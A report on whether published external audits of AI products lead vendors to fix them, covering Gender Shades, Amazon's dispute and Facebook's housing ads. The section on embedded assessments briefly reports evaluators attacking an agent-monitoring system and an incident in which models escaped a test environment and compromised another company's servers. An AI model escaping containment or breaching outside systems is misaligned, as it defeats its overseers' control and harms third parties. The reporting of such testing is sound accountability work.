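# Do Published External Audits Change What AI Vendors Do?

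## What an external audit is and what counts as a change by the vendor

An external audit of an AI system is a test of a named product by people whom its vendor, the company that sells or provides it, neither pays nor directs. Its purpose is to hold the vendor to account. University researchers, journalists and campaign groups run these audits, usually by giving the product the kind of input a customer would give it and recording what comes out. They then publish the results and name the vendor. They have audited face-recognition services, search engines, advertising systems and chatbots. Afterwards, some vendors repair the product, some take it off the market, and some change nothing.

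Auditing has roots outside accounting as well. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, trace it to government economists who devised audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the classic design, two testers who differ only in race ask about the same flat, and the researcher compares the answers they get. Many audits of AI systems work the same way, with test inputs in place of testers.

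In *AI auditing*, a review of audit studies and their effects, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count a study as an audit only if people separate from the system's builders assess a specific target against a stated expectation, for the sake of accountability. They exclude papers on fairness in the abstract and tests of hypothetical models that the researchers trained themselves. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) similarly included only empirical studies of systems in public use, keeping 62 of the more than 500 papers screened. This excluded interviews about how people perceive an algorithm and simulations of imaginary recommendation systems.

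### Who pays, who grants access and who decides on publication

Vendors also test their own products, and their employees can see far more than outsiders can. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), in which a team mostly at Google proposes such internal audits, points out that outsiders see only a system's outputs, and usually only after its public release. Employees can inspect training data and unfinished versions, and can argue for cancelling a launch. But their employer controls what happens to the findings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of researchers on Google's AI team whom the company dismissed and blocked from publishing criticism of large language models.

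A contracted evaluation is a test by an outside body under an agreement with the vendor. The newest form puts the evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases, both at developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and compromised another company's servers. Neither team could have done this work from outside, but the investigators at OpenAI could not query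 the model involved and had no power to make OpenAI let them.

Vendors have most of the control in such arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the public rarely sees the contract terms and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add that frontier companies largely determine who does the testing and who pays. Charnock's group recommends giving the vendor only a narrow right to redact sensitive material and leaving editorial control with the evaluators, but this is not yet settled practice.

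An external auditor gets its money from sources other than the vendor, uses whatever access the public has, and publishes without asking the vendor's permission. This gives a shallower view of the system but a more complete record for judging whether vendors act on criticism. If a vendor can hold back an unwelcome report, nobody outside can compare the number of faults the evaluators found with the number the vendor fixed.

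Some audits are hard to classify. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo yearly "independent audits", yet Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal because they have a contract with the platform. By the same reasoning, their work is a contracted evaluation, even though a law requires it. Independence is also a matter of degree. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask whether evaluators can choose their targets without approval, publish without restriction, continue their work across model releases, and run hostile tests without risking their access. A university team that uses an ordinary customer account may meet the first two conditions but fail the other two, since the vendor can close the account.

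The literature uses these terms in conflicting senses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls auditors "external" if the company hires them and "third-party" if it does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "audit" only for work that draws on non-public information, which would exclude nearly every test by journalists and campaigners. To keep the two practices distinct, this report uses "external audit" for work without a contract, "contracted evaluation" for work with one, and "third-party evaluation" for both together.

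### The stages of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: identifying the harm to look for, setting the standard the product should meet, measuring its performance, and communicating the result.

> Polish-speaking customers tell a consumer group that a company's support chatbot misinforms them about refunds. The group decides that the chatbot, made by a vendor called Alder, should do no worse in Polish than in English. It writes 500 refund questions with known answers in each language and asks the chatbot all of them. The chatbot gets 5 percent wrong in English and 25 percent wrong in Polish. The group publishes these figures and names Alder. It also tests a rival chatbot from a vendor called Birch, which gets 24 percent wrong in Polish, but does not publish that result.

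A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The 25 percent is a subgroup error, the share of test items from one group of people that the system gets wrong. The error gap is the highest subgroup error minus the lowest, here 20 percentage points. Alder is a target because the published audit names it, and Birch is a non-target, a comparable vendor that the audit does not name.

The vendor can later dispute any stage of the audit. Alder, for example, might object that refund questions are a tiny part of the chatbot's work, that equal performance across languages is an unreasonable standard, or that the group marked correct answers as wrong. Publishing the questions and marking rules makes such objections easier to settle, but it also gives the vendor an exact list of what to fix.

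### How vendors respond

Vendors' reactions range from saying nothing to shutting the auditor out. The table sets them out with the evidence that would establish each.

| Response | What Alder might do | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Make no statement | No reply to the auditor or the press by a stated date |
| Dispute | Call the questions unfair or the marking wrong | A public rebuttal, ideally with data that others can check |
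| Promise | Announce better Polish support | A dated statement with a commitment specific enough to check |
| Change of documents | Add a warning that the chatbot works best in English | Copies of the manual or terms from before and after |
| Narrow repair | Fix the answers to the published questions | Lower error on those questions, with little change on new ones |
| Broad repair | Improve Polish answers in general, and perhaps other weak languages | Lower error on new questions and for groups outside the original audit |
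| Withdrawal of the product | Switch off the Polish service or the whole chatbot | Customers can no longer get it, under this name or another |
| Restriction of the auditor's access | Close the group's account or threaten to sue | Blocked accounts, lawyers' letters, new terms that forbid testing |

The order is not a ranking, and a vendor can do several of these things at once or in turn. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, followed 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found many such sequences. Their cases include organisations that only used a system, as well as vendors. When users suggested that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm was racially biased, the company immediately promised to prioritise the problem, and it later stopped using the algorithm. When a user posted harmful advice from the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association,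 a US charity, one of its officials accused her of lying. The official retracted the accusation after an outcry, and the charity abandoned the chatbot.

Only the narrow and broad repairs count as remediation, meaning a change to the system that reduces the fault the audit found. The distinction matters because the responses that take less effort are also easier to document. Anyone can collect statements and revised manuals from a vendor's website, but detecting a repair takes another test. Silence is therefore ambiguous. Alder could fix its chatbot without announcing it, and only a re-audit, which repeats the earlier audit with the same or a comparable test, would reveal the fix. Private assurances are even harder to assess. After a post about Zoom's virtual backgrounds, which worked worse for people with darker skin, spread widely, Zoom invited the post's author to a call, and he came away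 convinced that the company was serious. Johnson and colleagues remark that such an exchange leaves the public unaware of what the company has committed to.

Withdrawal takes the fault off the market but doesn't repair it, and the abandoned technology can return in another product. The reasons for withdrawal can also be unclear. Johnson and colleagues, who worked from public material, suspect that shareholders or financial forecasts influenced some of the decisions behind the scenes. On restriction, *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) notes that researchers may be unable to afford a lawsuit even if they would win, so the threat of one may be enough to end an audit.

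### What a before-and-after comparison needs

Suppose the consumer group returns a year later and finds that Alder's error in Polish has fallen from 25 to 10 percent. The audit may not be the cause, because commercial AI systems change all the time for other reasons. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test three times over 13 months. A year after the first round, vendors had retired two of the four original models and removed another from the access route that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had fallen by about a fifth. A campaigner who had publicised that bias in the meantime could easily have claimed the drop as a partial repair. Facchini instead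 attributes such changes to competition on capability and cost, which leads vendors to constantly retrain, reroute and replace their models.

The comparison therefore needs a baseline measurement from before the audit was published, with the date and model version recorded. Two or three such measurements are better than one, because they show whether the error was already falling.

Showing that a vendor changed something also requires using the same test both times. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reran earlier audits in which automated accounts posed as users. TikTok had changed so much that the work took roughly nine person-months. One earlier study had found that following a creator influenced a user's recommendations most, whereas the rerun found that watching a video did. But switching to another evaluation metric could also produce completely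 different findings, so some of the apparent change may come from the method. Repeating the test exactly avoids this problem, but to distinguish a narrow repair from a broad one, the auditor also has to add new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), follow-up audits have often just repeated a one-time test at a later date. Two such tests, however careful, can show that a product changed, but not whether it changed in the week after publication or in the month before the second test. They also can't show whether the change will last.

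Finally, the comparison needs non-targets to show what would probably have happened without the audit. If Birch's error in Polish fell from 24 to 16 percent over the same year, it improved by 8 points without being publicly named. Alder improved by 15 points, so the estimated effect of the audit is 7 points. The auditing group can make this estimate only because it also tested Birch at the start. If it had tested Birch only at the end, it would know that Birch now does worse than Alder but not which product had improved more. The estimate also assumes that the two products would otherwise have improved at the same pace, and that nobody at Birch read the report and acted on it.

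The seven-point estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of just under 7 points either way, so an effect close to zero is barely compatible with these results. That margin comes from a rough calculation that treats the samples behind the four error rates, each of 500 questions, as independent. With only 100 questions per language, we could conclude very little from the same figures.

The unit used to report a change also matters. Alder's error in Polish fell from 25 to 10 percent, a drop of 15 percentage points, or 60 percent in relative terms. A drop from 2 to 1 percent is a similar relative fall, at 50 percent, but it prevents a wrong answer for only one customer in a hundred, while Alder's repair does so for fifteen. The error gap can also mislead. If Alder's error in English rose from 5 to 15 percent while the Polish figure stayed at 25, the gap would halve without any improvement for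 Polish speakers. A re-audit should therefore report the error for each subgroup as well as the gap.

### Four views of what audits achieve

Believers in public naming think that publishing results under vendors' names is enough to make them fix their products, and they usually cite Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis systems. Others think audits need legal force, because vendors reliably change only what a court or regulator can make them change. Advocates of private reporting expect vendors to fix more faults through coordinated disclosure or bug bounties. In coordinated disclosure, the tester tells the vendor first and publishes after a set period. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report faults under the vendor's rules. Sceptics think most vendor responses are cosmetic or hostile. In their view, vendors either use an audit to look accountable without fixing the fault, which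 is called audit-washing, or try to discredit the auditors and shut them out.

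## The case that public naming works: Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence for public naming comes from two linked studies of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, and found that most of each product's mistakes were on women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that all three vendors had since released new versions with much lower error rates for these women. Two vendors that the first study had not named still misclassified between a fifth and a third of them.

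### Why naming rivals together should work

Raji and Buolamwini argue that pressure on vendors has to come from outside, because a company has commercial reasons to keep its models and data private and few reasons to publish how its product fails. Some earlier auditors kept the vendors anonymous, which left customers and journalists with nobody to question. Others named a single vendor, whose competitors could ignore the result. Gender Shades named three rivals and scored them on the same test. If one improved, the others would look worse, and each knew the other two had seen the same figures.

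The pressure also depends on people understanding the result. Each product classified roughly nine in ten faces correctly overall, and Buolamwini and Gebru point out that a company could use such a figure to argue that its product is ready for sale. The results were much harder to dismiss when split by gender and skin type, because two of the three products misclassified more than one in three darker-skinned women as men. The auditors launched the study with a video, charts and a website, and the *New York Times* ran the story under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy".

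The auditors also chose to test each vendor's API, which lets other companies' programs send photographs to the vendor's software and get answers back. They used it as a developer building an app would. If they had tested a finished app instead, they couldn't have told whether an error came from the vendor's model or from something the app's makers had added. Using the API as advertised also lowered the risk of breaching the vendor's terms of service or US computer-crime law.

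Finally, the vendors got private notice before publication, which Raji and Buolamwini liken to the disclosure rules of software security. A vendor then has time to prepare a fix and a reason to do so, because the results will soon be public. Much of the appeal of public naming is that it requires neither a new law nor the vendor's cooperation.

### The test and its results

The project grew out of Buolamwini's own experience with face-analysis software. As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, she worked on an art installation that tracked people's head movements. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the installation's commercial software did not work reliably on darker faces, so the team had to ask a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate it. Buolamwini later ran her profile picture through four face-analysis demos.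 Two failed to find a face, and the other two got her gender wrong.

Testing a product on one face reveals little about it, and the standard sets of test photographs were not much help because most of the people in them were lighter-skinned. The share was 79.6 percent in one widely used set, IJB-A, and 86.2 percent in another, Adience. Only 4.4 percent of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a product could have misjudged every one of them and still scored above 95 percent.

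Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own benchmark, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries whose populations lie towards the darker or lighter end of the range of skin colour. The portraits were easy for the software because the sitters hold a fairly fixed pose in steady light, with a neutral expression or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday snapshots.

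A dermatologist then assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Gender Shades used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours. It recorded gender as male or female, based on names, titles and appearance, because the products returned only those two labels. These labels exclude non-binary people, and the vendors did not document whether their software was meant to detect sex or gender identity.

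Skin type and gender together divide the benchmark into four subgroups: darker-skinned women (21.3 percent), darker-skinned men (25.0 percent), lighter-skinned women (23.3 percent) and lighter-skinned men (30.3 percent).

The auditors picked Microsoft and IBM for their market share and large investments in AI. They added Megvii's Face++ because earlier research had found that face-recognition systems tend to do better on people from the region where their developers work. They left out Google, which had no publicly available gender classifier at the time. The table gives each product's error rate, in percent, in April and May 2017.

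| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The Face++ row shows why the auditors needed all four subgroups. Nearly all of Face++'s errors on darker faces were on women, and it did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other subgroup. Error rates by skin type alone, 16.5 percent for darker faces and 4.7 percent for lighter ones, would not have revealed this. For women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the products had error rates of 46.5 and 46.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

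Buolamwini and Gebru conclude that image quality cannot fully explain the differences in accuracy, even if the African parliaments published worse photographs. They checked this with the South African portraits, which had good resolution and covered the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women in these portraits, but it got 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women wrong. They are less sure that skin colour itself is the whole cause, since the training data may also have contained too few examples of certain facial shapes or of how women in some places wear their hair and dress.

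Gebru did the work as a graduate student at Stanford, but by the time the paper appeared she had a research post at Microsoft, one of the three companies tested. The paper still reported a 20.8 percent error rate for Microsoft, so there is little sign that she went easy on her new employer.

### Notice, publication and the vendors' replies

The auditors sent the paper to the three vendors on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed. (Buolamwini's Q&A page about the project, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, gives 22 December.) The *New York Times* published the results with the companies' names on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February.

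IBM released a new version of its API 66 days after the notice, which works out to 23 February, the day before Buolamwini's presentation, so she was able to show IBM's updated results alongside the earlier poor ones. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190. Corbett and Vanian (2018), in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*, date Microsoft's announcement to 26 June, so these counts must run from the private notice, not the press coverage.

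IBM was the most forthcoming of the three. It thanked the auditors and sent them a long statement saying it had already been working on the new version for nine months. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although IBM had used it to address the questions Buolamwini raised. If Puri's account is right, IBM started well before it received the notice, and the audit influenced how it checked and presented the new version more than its decision to build it.

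Microsoft also told the auditors that it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy. In June it announced that its team had expanded and revised its training and test data, started to collect new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It said that error for people with darker skin had fallen by "up to 20 times".

Megvii is the odd case because it answered neither the auditors nor a reporter from Quartz, yet released a new version one day after Microsoft. Raji and Buolamwini's account of competition would predict this, but the timing could also be a coincidence. The researchers found no public explanation from Megvii, though they searched only English-language company blogs and American media and may have missed a statement in Chinese.

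### The August 2018 re-audit

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three products again. They had not yet published the benchmark or shared it with any company, so no vendor could have trained its software on those files. They also tested products from two companies that Gender Shades had not audited. They chose Amazon after the news that it was promoting its face software to police, and Kairos, a small American company, because its chief executive had publicly discussed Gender Shades.

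The table sets the two rounds side by side, with error for darker-skinned women in percent and the error gap in percentage points.

| Product | Named in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 34.4 | 16.71 |
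| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 31.37 |

Raji and Buolamwini report a "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error" for darker-skinned women, measured in percentage points. In relative terms, error for this group fell by about half at IBM, 88 percent at Face++ and 93 percent at Microsoft. Face++ had the largest drop in percentage points, but Microsoft, which started with a lower error rate, eliminated the largest share of its errors.

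The vendors narrowed the gaps by improving their worst results, since error for lighter-skinned men changed by at most 0.3 points. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini take this as evidence that a vendor can make a product both fairer and more accurate, at least when the worst errors fall on a group the vendor has neglected.

In the re-audit, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from about one in five to about one in 65 on the same photographs, so these portraits, at least, already contained the information the software needed. This weakens the excuse that cameras' trouble with dark skin in poor light limits what any software can do.

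Some of the improvement might have happened without the audit, because the industry was improving quickly and the two measurements were about fifteen months apart. Raji and Buolamwini write that the vendors released new versions "within 7 months of the original audit", which is true if one counts from the notice in December 2017. IBM is also a weaker success than its two rivals. Its product still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six, an error rate closer to that of Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named, than to Microsoft's. IBM reported a much lower figure, but its test counted only the answers its software was most sure of.

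Raji and Buolamwini nonetheless conclude that the audit was far more effective for the companies it targeted than for the non-targets. Kairos's chief executive took the findings seriously in public, but its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. That fits the view that a vendor responds less to reading about other companies' failures than to being publicly named itself. The evidence is only suggestive, since the researchers have no 2017 baseline for Kairos or Amazon.

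### Amazon disputes the result

The follow-up, published on 24 January 2019, also named Amazon. Singer's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased* reported that the company had spent two years aggressively marketing its face software, Rekognition, to police departments and federal agencies. The next day Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published a rebuttal, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, calling the research misleading and its conclusions false.

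Wood's main objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong task. Facial analysis assigns general attributes to a face, such as a smile, glasses or a gender. Facial recognition compares one face with others to find out whose it is, which is what police use to look for a suspect. Wood wrote that the two features of Rekognition rely on different technology and training data, so an error rate for one cannot be applied to the other. ITIF, a technology think tank, agreed with him in *Note to Press* (2019) and complained that nearly all the press coverage had confused the two.

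Wood was right on the narrow point that the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark does not measure how often Rekognition matches a photograph to the wrong person, and Buolamwini did not claim that it did. According to WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*, she answered that a company with one biased face product should expect bias in its others and check them all. She developed this argument before Congress in May. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she described recognition as one of several face-analysis tasks and argued that the others can harm people without identifying anyone. Her example was a tool that, according to *The Intercept*, IBM had given the New York police for searching video by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair.

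Later evidence supported her suspicion about recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Raji and Buolamwini cite this result in their 2023 revision of the paper and warn readers not to assume that a vendor that repairs gender classification has also repaired recognition. The figures describe the industry broadly and don't establish how well Rekognition performed.

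Wood's next objection concerned the confidence score that Rekognition attaches to each answer. Customers can set a threshold and discard every answer that scores below it, and Amazon told police to set theirs at 99 percent. Wood complained that the researchers had not said what threshold they used, and that the results would look very different at the recommended level.

Buolamwini replied that software can be confident and wrong, and that people who use such tools often keep the default settings. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes a statement that supports her. A spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office, a Rekognition customer, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". The office later said that it used the software only for leads and that officers made the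 decisions.

A threshold also affects some groups more than others. In the 2017 test, IBM's software gave scores close to 1 for lighter-skinned people, but from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99 percent threshold would have excluded many more of the darker-skinned women. The error rate on the remaining faces might then look excellent, even though the software had given no answer for much of that group. If Rekognition's scores followed a similar pattern, Wood's preferred test would have hidden part of the fault.

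Wood's stronger objection was that the researchers had used an old version. Amazon made what he called significant improvements in November 2018, three months after the re-audit and two months before the paper came out. Buolamwini answered that customers may keep using older versions, and asked how many had switched. Her question was reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether Amazon had fixed the fault.

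Amazon cited its own test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found no significant difference between the groups in the accuracy of gender classification. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had disclosed too little about the images for anyone to judge the result. The choice of categories also matters. People classed as African American have a wide range of skin colours, so a sample of them could include few faces of the kind that the products in Gender Shades misclassified most often.

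Wood wrote that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to work together, and Buolamwini said she had not expected such a "hostile" reaction. By contrast, an IBM representative quoted in Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) described "a very fruitful relationship" with her. Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 prominent AI researchers signed a letter in April asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to police. The signatories included experts from Google, Facebook and Microsoft and a recent winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They also defended the study's methods and noted that many companies had replicated the work, according to Biometric Update's summary of the letter.

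Amazon is an awkward case for the theory of public naming. It had every incentive the theory relies on, including national press coverage and two large rivals with much better scores, but it attacked the test. It may also have fixed Rekognition, but we can't tell from Raji and Buolamwini's study because they measured the product only once, before they publicly named it.

### Changes beyond accuracy

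Raji and Buolamwini also looked for changes in how the companies were run. Microsoft announced a committee on AI and ethics in March 2018, and IBM published its "Principles for Trust and Transparency" in May. Both came within months of the audit, but the timing is weak evidence of its influence, since large technology companies had many reasons to publish principles that year. The announcements also don't show that any product improved.

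IBM's next move was more clearly linked to the audit but had a worse outcome. *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program* (Rivero, 2020) describes how the company released Diversity in Faces, a collection of a million photographs, in January 2019 and cited Gender Shades as a reason for it. The collection was meant to help developers train and test their software on a wider range of people, so that it would treat darker-skinned people more fairly. In March, the NBC reporter Olivia Solon revealed that IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the photographers or the people in them.

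Amazon shareholders cited the audit in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, mentioned Buolamwini's research when he called for government regulation of the technology, but he said that a "sweeping ban on all government use clearly goes too far".

Buolamwini never treated accuracy as the main goal. She testified that the improved products still performed worst on women of colour, and that a difference of a few percentage points affects many people when a system scans millions of faces. But she also argued that governments, advertisers and personal enemies can abuse a face-recognition system whether or not it is accurate. She asked Congress to stop police from adopting the technology until there were rules for it. By that standard, Microsoft's 1.5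 percent error rate was not a success, because a more accurate product is also a better surveillance tool.

### The 2020 halts on police sales

In June 2020, three companies did part of what Buolamwini had asked Congress for on their own. On 8 June, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to US senators that the company would no longer research, develop, sell or use face-recognition technology. Amazon followed with a pause of at least a year on police use of Rekognition. Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress passed a law regulating the technology.

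All three announcements came while large crowds across the United States were protesting the killing of George Floyd and demanding police reform. It is hard to say how much credit the audits deserve, and it probably differs between the companies.

IBM's retreat began long before the protests. Rivero notes that the company quietly removed its face-detection tool from the public API in September 2019, after the controversy over the Flickr photographs, and IBM said it had been winding down the service for existing clients for months. The protests may explain why Krishna announced the exit that week, but not why it began, which Rivero traces in part to Gender Shades. The repaired version of February 2018 was therefore on general sale for only about a year and a half.

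Amazon's response looks different. In early 2019, while the audit was still in the news, the company continued to cite the Washington County Sheriff's Office, a police customer, as a good example of what Rekognition could do. It paused police use seventeen months after Raji and Buolamwini named it, and only after the protests had made such sales a national issue. The audit gave critics evidence, but publication alone did not make Amazon stop.

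The three halts changed who could buy the software but not how well it worked, so none of them is remediation. All three were voluntary. Amazon had promised only one year, Microsoft had tied its decision to a federal law, and IBM's exit had no end date. Buolamwini called IBM's decision "a bold move in the right direction" and asked the company to give a million dollars to organisations that fight discrimination in technology. Raji noted that Amazon and Microsoft had more face-recognition customers than IBM, and hoped IBM's decision would make it easier for lawmakers to push for rules that would bind those two companies as well.

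## The case that audits need legal force: housing ads and hiring tools

People who think audits need legal force expect little from voluntary steps like the 2020 halts. In their view, a vendor fixes a fault when leaving it alone would harm the company more than fixing it. Bad press may add to that harm for a few weeks, but a court can order a repair, a regulator can impose fines, and a large customer can refuse to renew its contract. A published audit still matters, mainly as evidence that courts, regulators and customers can use.

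The longest test of this view is the dispute over housing advertisements on Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta. It began with an audit by journalists in 2016 and led to a court-supervised change to the advertising system. Outsiders tested the system several times during the dispute, so it is often clear which kind of pressure preceded which change.

### A promise that failed its first test

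In October 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories. It aimed the ad at people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook did not ask users for their race, but inferred these affinities from the pages and posts they liked. Facebook approved the ad in 15 minutes.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids publishing a housing ad that indicates a racial preference. ProPublica later clarified that its ad was not for housing, so the ad showed what the tool allowed but was not a discriminatory housing offer. Facebook answered that its policies already banned discrimination and that excluding a group can be harmless, for example when an advertiser runs separate campaigns in English and Spanish.

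ProPublica compared Facebook with the *New York Times*, which lost a lawsuit under the same act in 1989 and then agreed to check ads before printing them. More than 25 years later, the newspaper's software still rejected phrases such as "whites only" and flagged possible code words, such as "near churches", for human review.

Facebook soon promised to build tools that would detect housing, job and credit ads and disable ethnic targeting for them (Egan, 2016, *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity*). The company faced other pressure besides publicity. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had begun to examine its practices, and private plaintiffs sued it that November. The following February, Facebook's *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (2017) reported that the company would reject ads in these categories if they used the ethnic segments. Advertisers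 using other segments would have to certify that they obeyed the law. The company said it was "beginning to test" the detection technology.

In November 2017, ProPublica bought another ad with the same targeting, this time for a fictional flat, and Facebook approved it within minutes. The only changes the journalists could find were that "Ethnic Affinity" had become "Multicultural Affinity" and had moved to another menu. They then bought dozens of rental ads that excluded groups including Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every one and never asked for a certification.

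Facebook's filter missed all of ProPublica's ads. Facebook blamed a "technical failure" and said that its system had flagged millions of other ads. Both statements may be true, since ProPublica's purchases can't show how many discriminatory ads the filter caught elsewhere. HUD had already closed its inquiry. That timing fits the argument that audits need legal force, but nobody knows whether the filter would have worked better if the inquiry had still been open.

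Facebook's next step fits the argument less well. About a week after the second story, Fortune (2017) reported, it stopped letting any advertiser exclude the ethnic segments. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, announced the change in a letter to the Congressional Black Caucus. In early 2018 both ProPublica and a group of fair-housing organisations found that the block on excluding people by race worked. No court had ordered it, so a second round of bad publicity, with some pressure from Congress, had produced a real fix, though a narrow one, since advertisers could still exclude people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network.

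### What the lawsuits added

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued Facebook in March 2018. Its lead lawyer, Diane Houk, told ProPublica that fair-housing advocates had learned of the problem from its reporting. After that reporting, the alliance and its partners in New York, San Antonio and Miami copied ProPublica's method. They set up fake housing companies and bought ads that excluded groups such as "parents with teenagers" and people interested in disabled parking permits.

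Houk also explained that such a case depends on somebody running a test, because people an advertiser excludes never see the ad and so don't know they have a complaint. The audit gave lawyers a way to collect evidence that victims could not have provided.

Facebook called the lawsuit meritless. In a separate case in California, it argued that advertisers were responsible for their targeting and that it was immune under Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for other people's content. In August 2018 HUD also filed a complaint, and Facebook removed more than 5,000 targeting options the same month.

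In March 2019 Facebook settled with the alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a trade union and other plaintiffs. The Markup (2020) counted at least five lawsuits behind the agreement. Axios' *ACLU reaches settlement with Facebook over discriminatory ads* (2019) put the payment at $5 million. Facebook also made a larger concession, which Sandberg (2019) announced in *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising*: housing, employment and credit advertisers could no longer target people by age, gender or postal code. Sandberg called the changes "the result of historic settlement agreements". A joint statement from the parties, published by the ACLU (2019), added that Facebook would build a separate portal for such ads.

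The ban on postal-code targeting is the clearest case of litigation achieving what publicity had not. In November 2017 ProPublica bought a housing ad aimed only at Brooklyn postal codes with a white majority, and Facebook's software displayed a message that the "audience selection is great!" Facebook fixed racial exclusion about a week after ProPublica's story, but it took another 16 months to agree to end postal-code targeting, as part of settling the lawsuits.

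### Skewed delivery without skewed targeting

The 2019 settlement mainly restricted how advertisers could choose their audiences. But an ad's budget rarely covers everyone the advertiser has selected, so Facebook chooses which of them see it. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed that this step, called ad delivery, can skew an audience even when the advertiser includes everybody.

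The researchers identified two mechanisms that affect who sees an ad. Advertisers compete for people's attention in an auction, and some groups cost more to reach than others, so the audience depends on the size of the budget. Facebook also predicts how relevant an ad will be to each user, based partly on the ad's text and images. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female, even though the targeting was identical. A landlord who obeyed all the new rules could therefore still end up advertising mostly to white people.

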